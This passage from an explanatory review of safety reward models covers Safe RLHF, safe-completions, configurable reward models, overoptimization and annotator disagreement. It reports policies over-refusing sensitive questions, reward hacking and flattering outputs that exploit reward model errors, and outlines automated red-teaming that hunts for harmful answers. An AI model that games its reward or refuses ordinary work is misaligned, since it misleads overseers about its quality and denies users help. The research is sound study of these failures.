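where s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The opening term is the familiar comparison, with harm in place of preference. The sign terms fix the zero point. A harmless answer with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its sign term, while the same answer with a cost of +2 adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues explain this by imagining an answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of 0. Every mark then acts as a comparison with that imaginary answer.

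The zero point therefore has the same meaning for every prompt, unlike in an ordinary reward model. In practice, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the experiment put 86% of test answers on the correct side of zero.

Training then raises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require a cost of 0 or less for every answer, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. A limit on the average is much weaker. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of +9, the average is 0, which meets the limit the team set in the first round even though one answer in ten is very harmful. In later rounds they lowered the limit to −3, which makes such a result less likely but still possible.

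A multiplier, w, enforces the limit. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the policy in effect trains on

reward = (helpfulness − w × cost) / (1 + w)

and w changes as training goes on:

new log w = old log w + step size × w × (average cost − limit)

In the later rounds the step size was 0.04. If w is 1 and the average cost is 5 points above the limit, log w rises by 0.2 and w becomes 1.22, so cost goes from 50% of the total weight to 55%. If the average cost is instead 5 points below the limit, w falls to 0.82 and helpfulness counts for more. The change in log w is proportional to w, so w climbs faster the longer the average cost stays over the limit.

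The team compared the moving weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With fixed weights of 5 or more, the policy became safer but less helpful, and with weights of 0.5 or less it became more helpful but less safe. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving weight. GPT-4 also judged this comparison, which covered one model with 7 billion parameters, so it does not show that a carefully chosen fixed weight would do worse on a larger model.

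The best evidence for the method comes from the crowdworkers, who marked 53% of the starting model's answers as harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's, after three rounds of training. In direct comparisons, they also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of the time. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was weak on both counts, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Still, the result shows that people can judge a model to have become both safer and more helpful, and that the trade-off is less rigid than examples like the Ponzi scheme suggest.

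### Safe-completions: multiplying the scores

OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this went wrong with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When a user asked in dry technical language for the electrical details needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge, o3 answered in full. When a request for the same information began by asking how to light the charge from a distance, o3 refused outright. A malicious user could therefore get the information by wording the request technically, and a fireworks technician could be refused for wording it badly.

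The replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, judges the answer. An initial round of fine-tuning teaches the policy three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a high-level answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

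The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor and borderline violations. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's underlying goals in another way, for example by clearly explaining why the model will not help and offering a useful alternative. A refusal can therefore earn a good reward, but only if it does more than say "I can't help with that." When asked the pyrotechnics question in its technical wording, GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of specifications to request from suppliers.

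When the two scores are multiplied, improving the lower one raises the reward more. For an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.2, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.02. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but the formula is less strict about borderline answers. A completely helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 gets the same reward, 0.6, as a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6. How strict the training is depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for minor violations.

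OpenAI also rewrote part of the policy behind the safety score. Its rules on illegal activity used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, the model may now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not details that would help someone steal a car. It should still refuse when a user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

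### What human reviewers thought of safe-completions

Because the safety score measures compliance with OpenAI's own rules, it could rise without the answers seeming any safer to other people. Yuan and colleagues tested this with outside reviewers who never saw those rules. They randomly drew 2,000 prompts about illegal activity from a pool of safety-related ChatGPT prompts, and had three to five reviewers judge a pair of anonymous answers to each. The reviewers rated each answer's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with 2 or more counting as safe, and said which answer was more helpful or called it a tie.

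The team ran this for two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and training apart from the safety method. The released pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings counted as safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
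| Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, which is the better evidence, safe-completions improved safety modestly and helpfulness substantially. Excluding ties, reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful about 64% of the time. The most serious failures, those rated 0, fell more than the change in the average rating would indicate. They were 33% less common with safe-completions in the controlled pair, and 50% less common for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Reviewers also tended to prefer safe-completions when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

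Yuan and colleagues report that the differences in average safety rating are statistically significant. Several people rated each answer, but the margins of error are so small that the researchers probably counted every rating as independent. The true uncertainty is therefore likely to be somewhat larger. The experiment tested the whole method at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores, crediting good refusals, or teaching three kinds of response.

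An automatic grader scored four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, the model trained with safe-completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

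The graders also found that helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. That figure needs some care because the grading instructions reward the same behaviour that the training rewarded. They give 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 points to a refusal that teaches the user something about safety. The human comparisons are more convincing because nobody told the reviewers to prefer an informative refusal.

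### A safety score that reads its rules

In all of these designs, the safety reward model learns one standard of safety during training and must be retrained to apply a different one. But a games studio may want blood and fight scenes that a children's publisher would never print. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety reward model, built at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, that takes the rules as input along with the conversation. Its score is based on how much more probability the model assigns to the word "safe" than to "unsafe" as a verdict on the answer under those rules.

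Much of the training data compares the same answer under different rules. Language models wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, and the reward model learned to give the same answer a lower score under the stricter version. The conversations came from existing datasets, so this needed no new human annotation.

Language models do not always write a stricter rule when asked for one, so the team checked each pair by running a safety classifier with both versions. They kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the strict rule flagged more than 95% of what the lenient rule flagged. Two authors inspected 100 of the kept pairs and found 85% in the intended order, so some errors remain in the training data.

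Expressly permitting content changes the model's judgments much more than deleting the rule against it. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on harmful answers that each broke one rule. With the strict rule in place, the model flagged 84% of them. Replacing that rule with one that expressly allowed the content cut the figure by 71 percentage points, to about 14%. Deleting the rule cut it by only 12 or 13 points, so the model still flagged more than 70% of the answers, though they no longer broke any written rule. The model evidently applies a general notion of harm from its training when no rule covers the content.

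Jiang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with this model, multiplying the safety score by a separate helpfulness score, much as OpenAI did. This method requires safety scores that are meaningful between the extremes. On a test with unfamiliar rules, the new model's calibration error was about half that of the best alternative. They repeated the training for five sets of rules, including those of a film producer, a public prosecutor and a language-learning company. With their main reinforcement learning algorithm, training with the new model gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness for all five.

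In every case, policies trained with a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the safety scorer were safer but less helpful than those trained with the new model. Under the language-learning rules, for example, the policy trained with Llama scored 0.93 for safety and 3.0 for helpfulness, compared with 0.83 and 4.7 for the one trained with the new model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution in the Llama-trained policies. That is plausible, but a developer who worries mainly about harm might still choose them. The team did not study whether a policy could learn to follow the literal wording of its rules while defeating their purpose.

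### One borderline question under each design

The question about Ponzi schemes is a good test of these methods because a student, a novelist and a fraudster might all ask it. A model can reply in roughly three ways: explain everything, refuse, or explain how the fraud works while leaving out what an organiser would need. Meta has published scores from its two reward models for answers of each type. The full Ponzi explanation scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, the refusal about broken cars scored 0.95 and 0.20, and the limited answer about taxes scored 0.91 and 0.85. The table treats these as scores for three replies to the Ponzi question and shows what each design would do with them.

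| Design | Full explanation | Bare refusal | Limited answer | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, risky prompt tagged | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Refusal, narrowly |
| Llama 2, prompt not tagged | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.85 | Full explanation |
| MART, thresholds 0.8 and 0.4 | Rejected | Rejected | Kept | Limited answer |
| Safe RLHF, w = 0.5 | 2.15 | 0.06 | 1.93 | Full explanation, narrowly |
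| Safe RLHF, w = 1 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 2.02 | Limited answer |
| Safe RLHF, w = 10 | −0.85 | 2.55 | 2.26 | Refusal |
| Safe-completions | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.77 | Limited answer |

The Safe RLHF rows use the same scores converted to an unbounded scale, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows. Each developer's reward models would score the replies differently, so these borrowed scores can illustrate only the rules for combining scores.

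With Llama 2, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether someone tagged the prompt. With Safe RLHF, it depends on w, and therefore on how the policy is currently behaving on other prompts. With these numbers, the full explanation earns the most reward when w is below about 0.6, the limited answer when w is between about 0.6 and 5, and the refusal when w is higher. The same reply to the same question could gain reward early in a run and lose it later. MART and safe-completions both favour the limited answer, but only if the policy produces one. If it produces only the full explanation and the refusal, the prompt contributes nothing to MART's training, while safe-completions, which multiplies the two scores, gives the full explanation a slightly higher reward (0.21) than the refusal (0.19). OpenAI's initial fine-tuning on limited answers and informative refusals makes this less likely to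 happen.

Jiang and colleagues' model also multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, but its safety score would depend on whose policy it was given. The film producer's rules allow stories about fraud if the criminals face legal consequences and the text gives no actionable advice. Under those rules, the model would probably accept a full account of a Ponzi scheme as a plot outline but give it a lower safety score as a set of instructions. The language-learning company's rules do not mention fraud, but the model might well give the explanation a lower score under those rules too, because deleting a rule changed its verdicts so little.

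## The view that the score stops tracking people once a model is trained to raise it

Llama 2, Safe RLHF and safe-completions combine their scores differently, but all three assume that a higher score means a better or safer answer. Critics of reward models accept that this is usually true of ordinary answers, but they object that developers test a reward model on one set of answers and then use it on another.

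Held-out accuracy is measured on answers written before the policy was trained against the reward model. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because people would like them or because the reward model is wrong about them. If the policy at first writes a certain bad answer once in ten thousand tries, an error in that answer's score barely changes held-out accuracy. But if the score is far too high, training can make the answer common. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

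People can write such answers deliberately. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two replies to a question about American elections. One admitted to not knowing the answer. The other, which Anthropic researchers had written to mislead, explained the Electoral College fluently but got the number of electors wrong. The reward models scored the misleading reply much higher.

### Value plus error

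If a reward model's score equals an answer's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Anthropic's reward model did about as well on answers from its earliest policy. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score that is on average 2.5 points above the mean, but its true value is on average only 1.25 points above the mean.

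Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both averages set to zero,

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the fraction is one half, so half of the apparent improvement is real, no matter how strong the selection is. Best-of-1,000 selection raises the score by 4.6 and the value by 2.3. The gain in value is disappointing, but stronger selection never makes the answers worse.

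For quality to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The policy writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the rare answer has that feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model then ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers correctly, because it goes wrong only when the rare answer is in the pair. Best-of-N sampling gives these results:

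| Answers drawn | Average score | Average acceptability | Chance that the rare answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 87% |

The score rises with each row of the table, but acceptability peaks at four answers and is far worse at 100 than with no selection.

In practice, the irrelevant feature often correlates with answer quality up to a point. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This is a hazard in safety training because refusals often begin with an apology.

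An imperfect score does not have to produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no ranking and does no harm. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, depending on where the errors lie. Shang and colleagues count some reward errors as beneficial to training. The effect of training against a real reward model therefore has to be measured.

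### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the best-known measurements. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human annotators. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

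The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting policy, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimization produces gains, and β measures how quickly they erode. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a drift of 4. Gao and colleagues calculate the drift of best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N, which is slightly more exact than log N, so this peak would come at about 150 answers per prompt. They chose the curve after looking at values of N up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held.

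For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. As the proxies got larger, α stayed almost constant and β shrank, so the peak was higher and came at a larger d. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.4 to 1.8 and the drift at the peak from 7 to 20.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones didn't help. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss stood up to optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. This counts somewhat against the critics, because it suggests that a proxy's performance on ordinary answers helps predict how it will hold up in training.

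The 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit the proxy more than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Both peaked at nearly the same drift, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the best gold score each proxy could reach by picking among up to 8,192 answers. That peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 1.0, and multiplying the data by another 500, to 150 million, would raise it by only 0.8. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, which would mean slightly faster growth.

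### What a gold model leaves out

No human judged the outcome in either study, and the gold model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling produced the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-100 produced a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, which illustrates overoptimization. But best-of-30,000 produced a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55.

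The experiments therefore measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues say plainly that a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, is missing from their results. Annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model are invisible as well, so the curves may understate the problem. (People did judge the outcome in Meta's MART, where their results differed from the reward models', and in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.)

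The policies were also weak by the standards of 2026. Gao and colleagues did not expect any of them to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Scoring with a second reward model

A few months earlier, Bai and colleagues had run a test that relied more directly on human annotators. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training began to give higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

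This shows overoptimization with human labels, but its extent is hard to estimate. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so a shared weakness, such as a liking for confident prose, would raise both scores and go unnoticed. On the other hand, each reward model was trained on only half the data, and one trained on all of it should stay accurate under more optimization.

In the snapshot comparisons described earlier, the reward model predicted much more improvement than the crowdworkers found. Bai and colleagues traced a good part of the gap to the test itself, which based the predictions on single replies added to old conversations but had the crowdworkers hold whole new conversations with the models. When the reward model scored those new conversations, its predictions came closer to the human ratings but were still too high. The human evidence from that run supports a shortfall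 like the one in the value-plus-error example, not a collapse.

The failure was clearer in safety training, where many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. Declining to answer is easy to learn, and it is hard for another reply to score higher on harmlessness. The labels made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly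 fixed the problem. If this is typical, a safety score will stop being a good guide to human preference earlier in training than a helpfulness score will.

### Predicting the human gain in advance

In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a way to estimate the benefit before any optimization takes place. A developer has several people rate each of, say, 300 answers, and compares their ratings with the scores. For small amounts of drift, the expected gain in human ratings is approximately

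gain = A × d + B × d²

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, but it is derived mathematically and describes human ratings. A is 1.41 times the correlation between score and ratings, multiplied by the spread of the ratings. B depends on how the ratings behave among answers with unusually high or low scores, and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. Two scores can have the same correlation with human ratings but different values of B, which illustrates the critics' point.

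The team estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. When GPT-4o scored written summaries, shifting weight towards high-scoring summaries raised the average human rating by 0.068 at a drift of 0.1. The predictions were off by 0.012 on average, or by 0.017 using A alone. When a human rater's scores were used and checked against other raters, the gain was 0.215 and the predictions were off by 0.017 on average.

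These predictions of real human judgements are good, but they cover only the gentlest optimization. They were checked up to a drift of 0.1, while picking the better of two answers usually produces about 0.19. Bai and colleagues report that drift in their training runs was typically below 100, a bound a thousand times the highest drift checked. The main tests also reweighted summaries, translations and stories that people had already rated, so no policy could learn new ways to score well. In the one experiment with a trained policy, another reward model judged the outcome, and the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given. Choi and colleagues say that the method does not predict the effects of strong optimization.

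### Limiting the drift

Defenders of reward models generally accept that overoptimization happens but reply that developers can control it, typically by penalizing drift. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty, policies that had drifted equally far got the same gold score. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller drift, which had the same effect as stopping early. The team had some evidence that this result is sensitive to the training settings.

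Stopping early is still valuable, as the three-answer example shows, if the developer knows when to stop. Aouad and colleagues propose that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the drift of best-of-N also grows with log N, twice as many comparisons should support a choice among roughly twice as many answers. The rule gives only the rate of growth, so a developer needs some check other than the reward score to find the starting point. The obvious check is to have people compare snapshots.

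### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy puts data where the reward model is weakest. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gain = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, one round gives a gain of 1.4, two rounds 2.3 and four rounds 3.2. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount, so the benefit per round shrinks. This projection assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round, and the team did not test it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later experiments by Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

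Of the replies to this view, the one with the strongest support is to have people keep labelling answers as the policy changes, because people judged the result. Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the other's came in equal parts from early models, best-of-N sampling and newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but because both policies had the same number of comparisons, it separates the benefit of recent labels from the benefit of more labels.

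### Several reward models at once

A policy that exploits one reward model's error may not get high scores from four others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', again with a gold model in place of people. An ensemble's score can be either the average of its members' scores or the lowest of them.

Averaging reward models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the value-plus-error example, half of the apparent gain was real. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises it to only 62%, and adding more can never raise it above 67%. Reward models trained on the same annotators' choices surely share some errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a follow-up by Eisenstein and others whose title states its conclusion,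 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Asking people where policy and reward model conflict

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy to find the reward model's likely mistakes. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the method compares each answer's score with its probability under the policy, both relative to the other answers. If an answer's score is one standard deviation above average and its log-probability is one below, the conflict between them is 2. Prompts with large conflicts go to annotators, and the method uses their labels to correct the reward model before the policy trains on it.

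In the safety experiment, the policy and the reward model were trained on different categories of harm, with one in common. A separate cost model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. Ordinary training against the uncorrected reward model produced an average score of 3.92. Labelling the sharpest conflicts lowered the average to −2.90, while labelling the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it to −0.64. Conflict-based selection beat random selection at every setting and also on a helpfulness task, unlike the selective rule that Oh and colleagues tested.

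These results warrant caution, partly because the annotators were stronger reward models and GPT-4o, not people. In the −2.90 result, the same cost model supplied both the labels and the grade, though that overlap does not explain the improvement, since the result with GPT-4o's labels was −3.53. Random selection also did far better at the strictest setting, where it labelled the fewest answers, than at looser ones. Better targeting cannot account for that, and Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

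By design, the method also misses harmful answers that the policy readily writes and the reward model scores highly, because only conflicts between the two are reviewed. Liu and colleagues consider agreement between the policy and the reward model low-risk because they assume a strong starting policy.

### Repairing both models

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) targets those joint failures. Its system uses a language model to generate hostile requests and looks for cases in which the policy answers harmfully, the reward model favours a harmful answer, or both. It retrains the reward model on the cases it got wrong, then trains the policy against the corrected version. The order matters because a policy trained against the old reward model would still be rewarded for the same mistakes.

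On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. Training on a larger general-purpose safety dataset produced 88% safe answers. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. When the team repeated the search on the repaired system, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%.

A language model graded the answers, but three security researchers also labelled 100 of them, agreeing with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. The second search used the same kinds of request as the first, so the 4.3% shows only that the repair worked on failures of that sort. Liang and colleagues note that their search covers single-turn text requests and may miss rarer cases, such as long conversations. They also did not track human judgement during training against the repaired reward model, so it is unknown whether the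 repair delays the point at which a higher score stops meaning a safer answer.

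## The view that one score cannot stand for annotators who disagree

Some critics doubt that there is a single human preference for a reward model to match. If people disagree about what is harmful, "agreement with humans" could mean agreement with most of them, with their average judgment, or with whoever happened to label the data. Critics who worry about overoptimization, by contrast, assume that there is something people want and that the score diverges from it.

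Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call an answer safe and 40 call it harmful. A reward model trained to predict those labels gives the answer 0.6, which matches nobody's view. Comparisons have the same problem. If 60 people firmly prefer answer A and 40 firmly prefer answer B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher, although each group would want a large gap in favour of its own choice. The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards A.

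Training can then turn a moderate gap into a one-sided policy. With a drift penalty of 0.05, training to completion multiplies the policy's odds of writing A over B by more than 3,000. If the policy started out writing both equally often, it would end up almost never writing B, which 40% of people prefer.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

When a reward model is trained on all annotators' comparisons together, its scores do not always match the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this training in effect ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter prefers it to another option.

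Take three replies to a risky question. Sixty annotators like the full explanation best, then a limited answer, then a refusal. The other 40 put the limited answer first, the refusal second and the full explanation last. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Reply | Wins against full explanation | Wins against limited answer | Wins against refusal | All comparisons won |
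|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Limited answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The limited answer gets the highest score even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the full explanation to it. That may well be a sensible compromise, but it depends on the refusals being in the data. Without them, the full explanation would score highest, even if nobody's opinion of the full and limited answers changed.

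The theorem also implies that annotators can gain by misreporting. If the 60 pretend to prefer a refusal to the limited answer, the limited answer wins only 40% of its comparisons and the full explanation ranks first. Crowdworkers paid by the task have little reason to misreport, but users who care about the outcome might.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, work out when pooling is harmless. They assume that each person's judgement combines individual taste with the same penalty for anything unsafe. If taste can add or subtract at most 1 point and the penalty is more than 2, every annotator ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. Given unlimited comparisons, the pooled model does the same.

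Under their other, less reassuring theorem, the pooled model reproduces one group's entire ranking once that group's share of the comparisons passes a threshold. For the three replies above, the threshold is two-thirds. At 60%, the model does not reproduce the majority's ranking, but at 70% it does, with the full explanation winning 70% of its comparisons and the limited answer 65%. The threshold applies to the share of comparisons, not of people, so a few prolific annotators, like those behind most of Anthropic's red-teaming attacks, could pass it.

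Lin and Brown tested this on simulated movement tasks in which one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as the theory predicts, but it also over-rewarded the speed or direction that the majority preferred. When they gave the learned reward a heavy weight in new tasks, the simulated robots stayed safe but performed well only on tasks that suited the majority. Because the researchers simulated the users and built the shared safety rule into them, the experiments show what happens to a shared rule when data are pooled, but not whether real people share such a rule.

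### How far people agree about harm

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written versions of each request at different levels of harm, and the team mostly selected borderline ones, so these prompts drew more disagreement than ordinary user requests would. Ratings varied most in the middle-to-high range. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents.

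The team then tested whether language models could predict the ratings. They gave GPT-4.1 the ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict the ratings of the other 50. With one person's ratings as examples, its predictions for that person were off by about 20 points on average. With everyone's average ratings, they were off by about 25, hardly better than the 26 with no examples. Some of the gain from personal data could come from how people use the scale, since one person's 60 may be another's 80. The study covers prompts rather than answers, and it tested general language models and safety filters, not reward models.

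Demographic groups are poor predictors of how individuals rate harm. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain.

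Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found a similar pattern in ratings of answers to gender-related prompts. Among 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Yet agreement within each sex was also weak, at 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Separate reward models for women and men would each still have to average over much disagreement.

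In the same study, raters disagreed on 85% of items, but this figure overstates the disagreement because any difference on the five-point scale counted. Two people who both found an answer toxic were counted as disagreeing if one rated it 4 and the other 5.

### Whose views the scores match

If annotators differ, a reward model might resemble some people more than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and measured how far they were from each group's responses. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups by closeness was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

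That consistency is striking, but the percentages depend on how widely a model's scores are spread as well as on how it ranks the answers. A model with tightly bunched scores will look close to any group whose opinions are evenly split. This might explain some of the pattern, and the choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. Most of the data also dates from late 2024, so the models were old by 2026 standards.

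Even if a score favours some people's views, the annotators may not be the cause. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama favoured words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than the 86,000 in Anthropic's first batch. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after roughly 100,000. One-word answers are very different from real safety judgements, but the result suggests that hiring a more representative group of annotators would not by itself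 produce a representative score.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, by Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), is a broader test of 27 models that looks closely at five leading ones. On 1,183 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, the five ranked the safe one higher 84% to 92% of the time. Four of them did worst in the discrimination category. The five also preferred actions that follow social norms to actions that break them 88% to 95% of the time.

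Stereotypes gave a more uneven picture. In this test, each model chose between a sentence that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. One of the five, Skywork-8B, preferred the contradicting sentence in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral. By topic, though, it did so in 60% of the pairs about religion and 57% of those about race, but only 42% of those about occupations and 36% of those about gender. The opposing biases cancelled out in the average. (Only 78 of the 2,123 pairs were about religion, so that figure is rough.)

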